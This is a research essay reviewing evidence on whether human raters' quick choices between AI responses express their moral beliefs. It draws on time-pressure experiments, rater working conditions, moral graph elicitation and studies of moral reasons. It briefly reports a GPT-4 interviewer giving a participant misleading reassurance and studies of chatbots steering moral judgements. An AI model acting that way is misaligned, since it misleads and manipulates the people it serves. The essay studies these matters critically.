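| Dilemma | 35-second limit | 35-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Average of all four | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The difference between the averages could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Another 311 students in Sweden judged the dilemmas either under cognitive load, where a second task took up some of their attention, or in an easier control condition. Some had first watched a seven-minute video while trying to ignore words on the screen, and others also had to remember seven-digit numbers while they judged. Students under load gave consequentialist answers 46.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50.7 per cent for the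 control group, a difference that could also be due to chance. Tinghög and colleagues conclude that neither time pressure nor cognitive load affected moral judgement overall.

That conclusion fits the average results better than the results for each dilemma. Hurried people were more willing to push the stranger off the footbridge, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. Guessing could explain the difference, since 25 per cent would have approved of pushing him if 29 per cent of the hurried group had tossed a coin and the rest had answered like the group that waited. But guessing can't explain the switch dilemma, where the hurried group's answers were further from an even split than those of the group that waited.

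The two groups may also have had similar amounts of time to think. The footbridge dilemma and its question are about 120 words long, which takes half a minute to read at a typical adult speed of 240 words a minute. The 35 seconds seem to have covered reading as well as answering. If so, the hurried group had at most about five seconds to think after reading, and the other group had to wait only about five more before answering. Tinghög and colleagues used a question about drawing coloured jellybeans from a bowl to check that deadlines make people rely more on intuition, but that test had a 7-second deadline and a 20-second wait.

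Rehren found a similar average after combining 68 studies with 14,003 participants, including the studies by the four teams described so far. The studies used deadlines, distraction, fatigue, or instructions to think carefully. People with more opportunity to reflect gave slightly more consequentialist answers, but the difference was only 0.06 standard deviations and not statistically significant (p = 0.057). If answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the reflective group would be more consequentialist than one from the other group about 52 per cent of the time. Small studies that contradicted Greene's theory also seem to have gone unpublished. When Rehren adjusted for them, the difference became −0.02.

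Many verdicts can change even when the average effect is near zero. If ten people switch from yes to no when they have longer to think, and ten others switch from no to yes, the group's average stays the same. Most of the experiments in Rehren's analysis compared two separate groups, so they would miss these changes.

Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object to the labels themselves. Someone who refuses to divert the trolley may be obeying a duty, but she may also have made a mistake, guessed or relied on some other moral outlook. Researchers who count every refusal as deontological are assuming the theory they want to test. The objection weakens the conclusions drawn from these experiments about how people reason, but not the simpler findings about whether answers changed with time.

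### Driving, punishment and helping

Deadlines had clearer effects in some other tasks. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) used pictures based on the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car had to kill either one pedestrian or its one passenger. People with five seconds to choose sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5 per cent of the time, compared with 36.5 per cent for people with 30 seconds. When the car had two passengers, people judging as bystanders sacrificed the pedestrian 26.4 per cent of the time if they had five seconds, compared with 42.2 per cent for those with more time.

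Participants could ignore the timer, so Frank and colleagues excluded people in the five-second group who took seven seconds or more and people in the 30-second group who took less than seven. The exclusions removed almost a quarter of participants in the first experiment. They also removed slow people from one group and quick people from the other, so the groups may have differed in more than their time limits. A laboratory experiment with 128 people in Denmark enforced the limits and excluded nobody. The gap between the groups was smaller but remained. From a bystander's perspective, participants sacrificed pedestrians 38.8 per cent of the time with a five-second limit and 49.6 per cent with a 60-second limit.

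In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) had participants play 20 rounds of a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to exploit the other. Participants could then pay a few cents to take ten times as much from their partner. The researchers called it moral punishment when a player who cooperated punished a partner who did not. In the first experiment, with 206 people, a five-second limit made moral punishment less likely and indiscriminate punishment more likely. In the second, with 508 people, a 30-second pause to think made moral punishment more likely.

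In a third experiment, all 527 participants had the 30-second pause. Those told to think about whether punishment would be profitable were less likely to punish morally than those told to think about fairness. The effect of extra time can therefore depend on what people think about. A rater with ten extra minutes may spend them checking dates and formatting without considering whether the response is morally right.

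Zhang and Huang (2026), in *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, found that students chose to help others more often under time pressure, though the choices were hypothetical and nobody had to give up anything real. They gave 150 students in China 30 everyday situations in which somebody needed help while the student was busy with something important. Students chose to help 34 per cent of the time with no limit, 62 per cent with three seconds to decide and 69 per cent with 1.9 seconds. In a second experiment, with 120 students, the person in need was a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger. The shortest limit raised helping from 91 to 98 per cent for friends, from 62 to 75 per cent for acquaintances and from 19 to 35 per cent for strangers.

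The experiments used very different limits:

| Experiment | Deadline | Comparison | What the deadline covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suter and Hertwig, first experiment | 8 seconds | 3-minute wait | The question, after reading |
| Cummins and Cummins, first experiment | About 4.4 seconds, plus 2 | No limit | The question, after reading |
| Tinghög and colleagues | 35 seconds | 35-second wait | Apparently both reading and answering |
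| Frank and colleagues, online | 5 seconds | 30-second limit | Choosing between two pictures |
| Philippsen and colleagues, first experiment | 5 seconds | No limit | Each decision in the game |
| Zhang and Huang | 3 or 1.9 seconds | No limit | The decision, after reading |

These differences could explain some of the conflict. A time limit that includes reading time may leave people confused about the facts, whereas one that starts after reading mainly limits how long they can weigh them. Rehren suggests that time pressure often reduces comprehension, which would make it a poor test of Greene's theory. A study of raters, however, would also need to measure reduced comprehension.

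Suter and Hertwig asked what was morally right, while Zhang and Huang asked what people would do. A student may believe that she ought to help a stranger but admit, after thinking about it, that she would probably finish her own work. If she had first said she would help, her quick answer would be closer to her moral belief than her slow one. In the punishment game, fairness competed with the player's own money, a conflict absent from the trolley dilemmas. None of these experiments shows that a slower answer is always the more moral one.

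### How long raters have

The most detailed public evidence on raters' time concerns GlobalLogic, a contractor whose workers rate the output of Google's chatbot Gemini. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces the newspaper's report, which draws on interviews with ten of Google's AI trainers. One rater said she had 30 minutes for each task when she started, but only 15 about six months later. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each, sometimes more.

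In The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, another worker, hired in 2024, described doing dozens of tasks a day at about ten minutes each. Her work included flagging violent and sexual material, so that pace may not be typical of comparing responses. The Guardian put pay at $16 to $21 an hour.

The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic workers hired through staffing agencies earned about two thirds as much as their colleagues, and that hundreds of workers lost their jobs in early 2025. The Alphabet Workers Union also complains of unequal pay and job insecurity in *globallogic pay parity*, though a union making demands is an interested party. A rater who fears dismissal has a reason to submit a verdict before the timer runs out, even if she has not made up her mind.

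Claims about the whole industry are less precise. The sociologist Casilli says in *New Report by AFP* that most data labellers have no employee protections, and calls them a "digital underclass". AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* (2025) reports an accusation of wage theft against Scale AI, which owns the rating platform Outlier. These claims concern pay and contracts, so they don't show how many minutes a rater at another company has to make a judgement.

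The figures for GlobalLogic come from individual workers and give the time allowed for a whole task. They do not measure how long anyone spent thinking about whether a response was right.

### What a hurried rater may miss

Even a ten-minute task allows far more time than any deadline in the experiments. Reading two 500-word responses at 240 words a minute takes a little over four minutes, which leaves almost six minutes of a ten-minute task or almost 11 of a 15-minute one. If raters only had to decide, they would seem to have plenty of time.

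A trolley dilemma states its moral problem in a few sentences, and the question then repeats it. A rater comparing AI responses has to find the moral problem herself while also checking facts and applying a list of instructions. Suppose a user asks how to get Friday off, and both responses are long guides to requesting leave. Response B is slightly longer and better organised, but its ninth suggestion is to falsely claim food poisoning. A rater who skims may miss this and think both responses are equally honest.

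The Bradley-Terry formula can illustrate how much hurry could change a rater's choices. Suppose response A is honest and response B contains a lie. A's honesty adds 2.0 to its score if the rater notices the lie, and B's length and layout add 0.5 to B's score. When she notices the lie, A leads by 1.5 and she picks it about 82 per cent of the time. When she misses it, B leads by 0.5 and she picks A about 38 per cent of the time. If she read carefully and noticed such lies 95 per cent of the time, she would pick A in about 80 per cent of comparisons. If hurry cut her detection rate to 25 per cent, she would pick A in only about 49 per cent, even though her view of lying had not changed.

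Misreading a scenario can affect verdicts even without a deadline. In one of their driving experiments, Frank and colleagues expected people to sacrifice a pedestrian more often if he was crossing against a red light, but people did so less often. They concluded that participants had probably thought the light was for the car. With clearer pictures in the laboratory, the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian were 3.6 times as high when he was crossing against the light.

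The deadline experiments do not test whether hurry makes raters rely more on length or format, because none of them used long responses. Chen and colleagues found that longer responses received higher ratings, but this does not show that lack of time was the reason, since raters may like detail. Hurry could also favour shorter responses, if a tired rater prefers the one that is quicker to read.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning raters either five or 30 minutes to judge the same pairs of responses. The moral flaw would be in the longer response in some pairs and in the shorter one in others. The researchers would then ask whether the raters had noticed the flaw. If the hurried raters noticed it less often, and those who missed it favoured the longer response, hurry would have changed their choices without changing their moral beliefs.

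### Haidt's case for the quick verdict

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt would question the assumption that a slower moral judgement is a truer one. In his social intuitionist model, published in 2001, automatic emotional reactions produce most moral judgements, and people use reasoning mainly to defend them afterwards. In support, Tinghög and colleagues note that people are often "dumbfounded" when asked to explain a moral judgement. On this view, a rater's first reaction to the sick note is her moral judgement, and another ten minutes would mostly give her better arguments for it.

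Tinghög and colleagues consider their results consistent with Haidt's model, since people who had to wait gave much the same answers on average as people who had to answer quickly. Wu's experiment with swapped responses also fits the model, because some participants readily justified a choice they had not made. But students who answered twice in Cummins and Cummins's study sometimes revised their verdicts on the hardest dilemmas, and a pause changed how people punished. So at least in some cases, people who reflect seem to do more than defend their first reaction.

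A quick verdict can also come from earlier reflection. Tinghög and colleagues suggest that people may do most of their important moral reasoning while growing up, then apply the resulting rules without effort. A rater who decided long ago that lying to an employer is wrong can reject the sick note in two seconds, and her choice will express a considered belief. She is less likely to have a settled answer to a newer question, such as whether a chatbot should refuse to write the note for an adult who insists. Extra time should matter more for new questions, although these experiments did not compare them with familiar ones.

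Even if Haidt is right about where moral judgements come from, a rater can react only to what she has noticed. If she stopped reading before the suggestion about food poisoning, her choice of B does not express even a quick moral judgement about it.

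## Comparisons designed to isolate moral judgement

With more time, a rater is more likely to notice a lie in a response, but she may still choose based on tone or usefulness. Some researchers have therefore changed what raters compare. They ask people to compare values instead of responses, or they write pairs of responses that are nearly identical except in one moral respect and ask what makes one version better.

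### From an opinion to a value

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes a method called moral graph elicitation. It follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want one that is open and that suits an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cares about for its own sake.

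Each participant starts with a difficult question that a user might ask a chatbot, and says what the answer should take into account. An interviewing chatbot, built on GPT-4, then asks what she pays attention to when she makes such choices. If she replies with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects, when she has lived by it, or what someone she admires would pay attention to. It uses her answers to write a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to attend to. She can ask for changes to the card.

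Suppose a participant says a chatbot should never help anyone lie to an employer. When the interviewer asks about a lie she once refused to tell, she remembers worrying about the colleagues who would have had to cover for her. Her card might then include an instruction for the chatbot to look for people whom a lie would burden. A response comparison would have recorded only that she rejected the response with the false sick note.

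### Judging which value is wiser

GPT-4 merges cards that express the same value, and participants then compare the remaining values. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given situation if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second in that situation. The wiser value might clarify what really mattered about the other, or balance it against further concerns.

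Participants read a story, written by GPT-4, about somebody who moves from one card's value to the other's. They say whether that person became wiser, or answer "not sure", rather than simply picking one of the two cards. In a story about parenting, the character at first wants to instil discipline, then realises that she wanted it for the sake of achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can do more for both. Each participant judges three stories. If a majority agree that the character became wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one. These arrows make up the moral graph.

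Klingefjord and colleagues find the winning value for each situation with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages by the links between them, which also counts indirect support. If people judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and some third value wiser than curiosity, the third value also gains from the first judgement, though nobody compared it with discipline. This assumes that judgements of wisdom carry over from one comparison to the next, which they say needs more research.

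A values card contains no scolding and no help with the user's task, so this comparison avoids much of the bundling in a pair of responses. But GPT-4 writes each story to make the change look like progress, so participants read a case for only one direction. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. One could test this by showing other participants a second story in which the character moves the opposite way. If most participants in each group thought the character had become wiser, their verdicts would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the values.

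### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three questions: a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent ended up with a card. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with one small cycle.

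Afterwards, 89.1 per cent felt that the process represented them well, and 75.2 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also tried Pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on one another's, with two further samples of 300, and it scored worse on such questions.

Another result, also 89 per cent, is harder to interpret because the paper describes it in two ways. In the main text, participants saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent agreed that theirs was in a fair position. In an appendix, the same figure is the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The second version would be much better evidence of what people believe is right, because people can accept a result as fair and still think it is wrong.

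Participants also saw a mix of cards from all three questions and picked the ones they thought wise for the question they had chosen. They accepted 38.2 per cent of the cards written for that question and 38.3 per cent of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values apply beyond the case that prompted them. The similar rates may also mean that the cards are so general that people cannot tell which came from a question about abortion and which from one about homework. That would make the cards less useful for learning what people think is right in a particular case.

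### What an interview can change or leave out

The paper includes the full interview of a participant who first said the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. The chatbot asked about her faith and her past decisions, then offered a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot told her the card concerned only its dealings with her. She agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. The reassurance was misleading because the method is meant to combine participants' values into one guide for a model's behaviour.

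Her card doesn't mention killing either. She said she had changed her mind about abortion as her faith matured, so her first answer may well have been a considered moral belief, not a slogan of the kind some people repeat with little thought. Klingefjord and colleagues want to get past ideological statements to the personal values behind them, and their interview recorded how she makes decisions but left out her verdict on abortion. A developer who wants to know whether people think it wrong to write the false sick note could miss the answer in the same way.

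Other evidence suggests that a chatbot can steer people on moral questions. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice changed whether people thought it right to sacrifice one life to save five, even when it gave no argument. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), one participant recalled thinking an option was categorically wrong until the AI called the situation ambiguous. An interviewer that mostly asks questions should have less influence than an adviser, but in the abortion interview the chatbot began nearly every turn by summing up what the woman seemed to value, and she rarely disputed the summary.

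Some researchers see this influence as useful. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people often form preferences by reflecting, and uses dialogue with a language model to help them do so. People can form considered beliefs during an interview, but those beliefs should not depend on who conducts it. When the moral graph was announced on the forum LessWrong, in *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, a reader asked whether the researchers had data on what happens when the process varies in sensible ways. Interviewing the same people twice, with a different model and question order each time, would partly answer this.

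### "Full-Stack Alignment"

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a general programme for AI systems and for institutions such as markets and regulators. Its core contributors include all three people who wrote the moral graph paper, so it is not an independent endorsement.

They argue that preferences mix values with impulses, social pressure and addiction. Someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to her family. Economists have tried to exclude the distorted choices, but this requires a prior view of what counts as a distortion, which can't be derived from the choices themselves. Even deciding which comparisons to show people takes a theory of value. To find out whether somebody values integrity, a researcher has to know that integrity shows when honesty conflicts with kindness,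 or when a promise becomes hard to keep.

Edelman and colleagues also object to values written as plain text, such as an instruction to "be helpful", because this format leaves too much open and allows slogans. They propose "thick models of value", which restrict the form a value can take without dictating its content, much as grammar restricts sentences. Moral graph elicitation, for example, accepts only criteria that people see as part of living well, and requires a new value to improve on an old one by correcting an omission.

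They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, and list how to distinguish real help with moral thinking from subtle manipulation as an open question. They present no new data on whether values cards match people's moral beliefs. They cite the 89 per cent figure again, but this time as the share of participants who found both the process and its output fair.

### Pairs labelled by standard

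A simpler approach keeps the choice between two options and asks people what kind of difference they see. For *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) wrote pairs of short phrases to test whether language models use separate internal components for moral judgement. They found that the models mostly use the same components for every kind of evaluation. The way they checked the pairs is also useful for training chatbots and studying raters, although the pairs were not meant for either purpose.

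The two versions of a pair differ by one to three words or parts of words. In most pairs, one version is better by a moral standard or by one of four others:

| Standard | Example (better / worse) | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / mocking a crying child | 80 |
| Prudential (one's own interests) | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip | 37 |
| Etiquette (manners and convention) | Greeting / avoiding the host at a party | 22 |
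| Aesthetic | Trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Epistemic (evidence and reasoning) | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |

Another 40 pairs describe better and worse things or situations, with nobody's conduct at issue.

Five annotators judged 242 pairs without knowing which standard the researchers had in mind. They said which version was better, how much worse the other was, and whether the pair involved a judgement of anyone's action, choice or work. If it did, they rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference concerned each of the five standards.

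Before collecting any ratings, Liga and colleagues set the rule for keeping a pair. At least four of the five annotators had to choose the version intended to be better, and at least four had to see the intended type of difference (moral, some other standard, or no judgement of conduct). The median moral rating also had to be at least 2 for the moral pairs and at most 1 for the others. They kept 227 pairs. The moral pairs had an average rating of 2.8, compared with 0.2 for those that involved another standard.

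These comparisons tie the choice to a moral judgement much more closely than ordinary ones do. On Liga and colleagues' questions, a rater who rejects the false sick note because lying is wrong would give a high moral rating, and one who rejects it because the user would get caught would give a high prudential rating. The phrases also leave little room for differences in tone or length, and there is no user to please. The link is slightly looser than it looks. The four annotators who chose the intended version may not be the same four who saw the intended standard, so the rule guarantees only that at least three of the five did both.

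The method's main weakness is that it keeps only the pairs on which people agree. Almost everyone thinks it is better to comfort a crying child than to mock him, so researchers cannot use such pairs to test whether people's choices follow their beliefs when those beliefs differ. In the 15 pairs that failed, another standard mattered about as much to the annotators as the one the researchers intended. Real requests are often like that, as with the sick note, which is dishonest, risky and inconsiderate. A developer could keep the five ratings but drop the agreement requirement to learn which raters had chosen on moral grounds in a disputed case.

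Even if people rated responses on each standard separately, someone would still have to decide how to combine the standards. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) notes that some people think moral reasons always override reasons of politeness or law, while others think politeness or law should sometimes take precedence.

A pair designed to isolate moral judgement can also omit the answer people would most like to give. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, took 307 dilemmas with two options and added a compromise and an option that reframed the problem. People chose one of the additions about 60 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from random picks among four options. But the compromise alone received more than a third of the choices, compared with the quarter expected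 by chance. In the sick note example, many raters might prefer a response that drafts a frank, last-minute request for a day off.

### The same verdict for different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a shared verdict can hide. The researchers selected 500 short moral questions from ETHICS, a public test for language models, and three annotators from a pool of five answered each one. In 100 of the questions, annotators judged whether an act was morally wrong. Those who thought it was ticked one or more of ten principles to explain why, such as harm, honesty, justice, gratitude or respect. Another 100 asked whether an excuse for not doing one's duty was reasonable, and annotators could then be asked to choose from the same list.

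Across all 500 questions, two annotators gave the same verdict 88 per cent of the time. To compare their reasons, Machidon and colleagues used the Jaccard overlap:

overlap = number of principles that both people ticked / number that at least one of them ticked

If one person condemns the sick note for harm and dishonesty, and another for dishonesty and injustice, they share one of the three principles used between them, so their overlap is 0.33. The average overlap was 0.42 for wrong acts and 0.27 for excuses.

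These figures are not directly comparable with the 88 per cent. Two people answering at random would agree half the time on a yes-or-no question, but would rarely tick the same few boxes out of ten. Some of the principles are also similar, so one person may tick "harm" and another "respect" for the same objection to mockery. Even so, with an overlap this low, a rater's verdict is not a safe basis for inferring her reason or predicting how she would judge a new case.

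The principles raters tick may not be their real reasons either, since people can sincerely justify even a choice they never made. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of kidney allocation, acknowledges that it cannot detect considerations that participants left unspoken. Researchers can test a stated reason by changing the facts it refers to. If a rater says she rejects the sick note because of the burden on colleagues, she should object less when the office is closed on Friday anyway. If she objects just as strongly, something else probably explains her objection.

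### A quick choice and a considered verdict from the same rater

Researchers could test most directly whether choices express moral beliefs by asking the same raters for both a quick overall choice and a considered moral verdict on the same responses. No published study appears to have done this. The raters at Peking University judged harm as well as overall quality, and participants in the experiment on refusals rated both satisfaction and ethics, but neither group revisited the question after reflection.

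*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating moral judgement. In the study, 121 people in the United States and Britain filled in a standard questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. The researchers used each person's answers to work out which option that person's values favoured. If someone ranked kindness to people close to them above achievement, for example, their values favoured going to the party.

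For every dilemma, participants saw replies from three AI advisers and chose the one they would want to ask about a similar decision:

| Adviser | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Recommends the opposite decision, for reasons based on the person's own value | 40% |
| Recommends the favoured decision, for reasons based on her own value | 31% |
| Recommends the favoured decision, for reasons based on the competing value | 29% |

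A developer who treated these choices as votes for the recommended decision could be wrong to conclude that people often favour what their values oppose. Park and colleagues never asked participants what they thought was right in each dilemma, and a general questionnaire may predict those judgements poorly. People may also like to consult someone who disagrees with them. When participants instead chose advisers for new tasks, some of which the AI would carry out for them, they no longer favoured the adviser who had recommended against their values.

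Two other studies asked the same people for a judgement twice. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026), three annotators chose an action in each of 100 dilemmas from the description alone, then chose again after reading the consequences of each option. They were choosing between actions, not AI responses, and they made the second choice with new information as well as more thought. In Liang and colleagues' experiment on shopping advice, people rated their satisfaction immediately and again after learning how the purchase had turned out. Satisfaction with the conventionally trained chatbot fell sharply between the two ratings. This design is nearly right for isolating moral judgement, but people were asked about satisfaction instead of morality.

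A direct test would need to separate the effect of reflection from ordinary inconsistency. Raters could first choose between pairs of responses at their normal working speed. A week later, one group would repeat the task unchanged. A second group would see the same pairs with unlimited time and all the relevant facts, and judge whether each response was right to give. They could also reject both responses. If the first group repeated 80 per cent of its choices, but the second group's moral verdicts favoured their original choices only 60 per cent of the time, inconsistency alone could not explain the difference. A third group, given unlimited time but the original question, would show whether the extra thought or the moral question caused it. In many of the pairs, the morally worse response should be friendlier or more useful, because otherwise a rater who chose on tone would appear to have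 chosen on principle.
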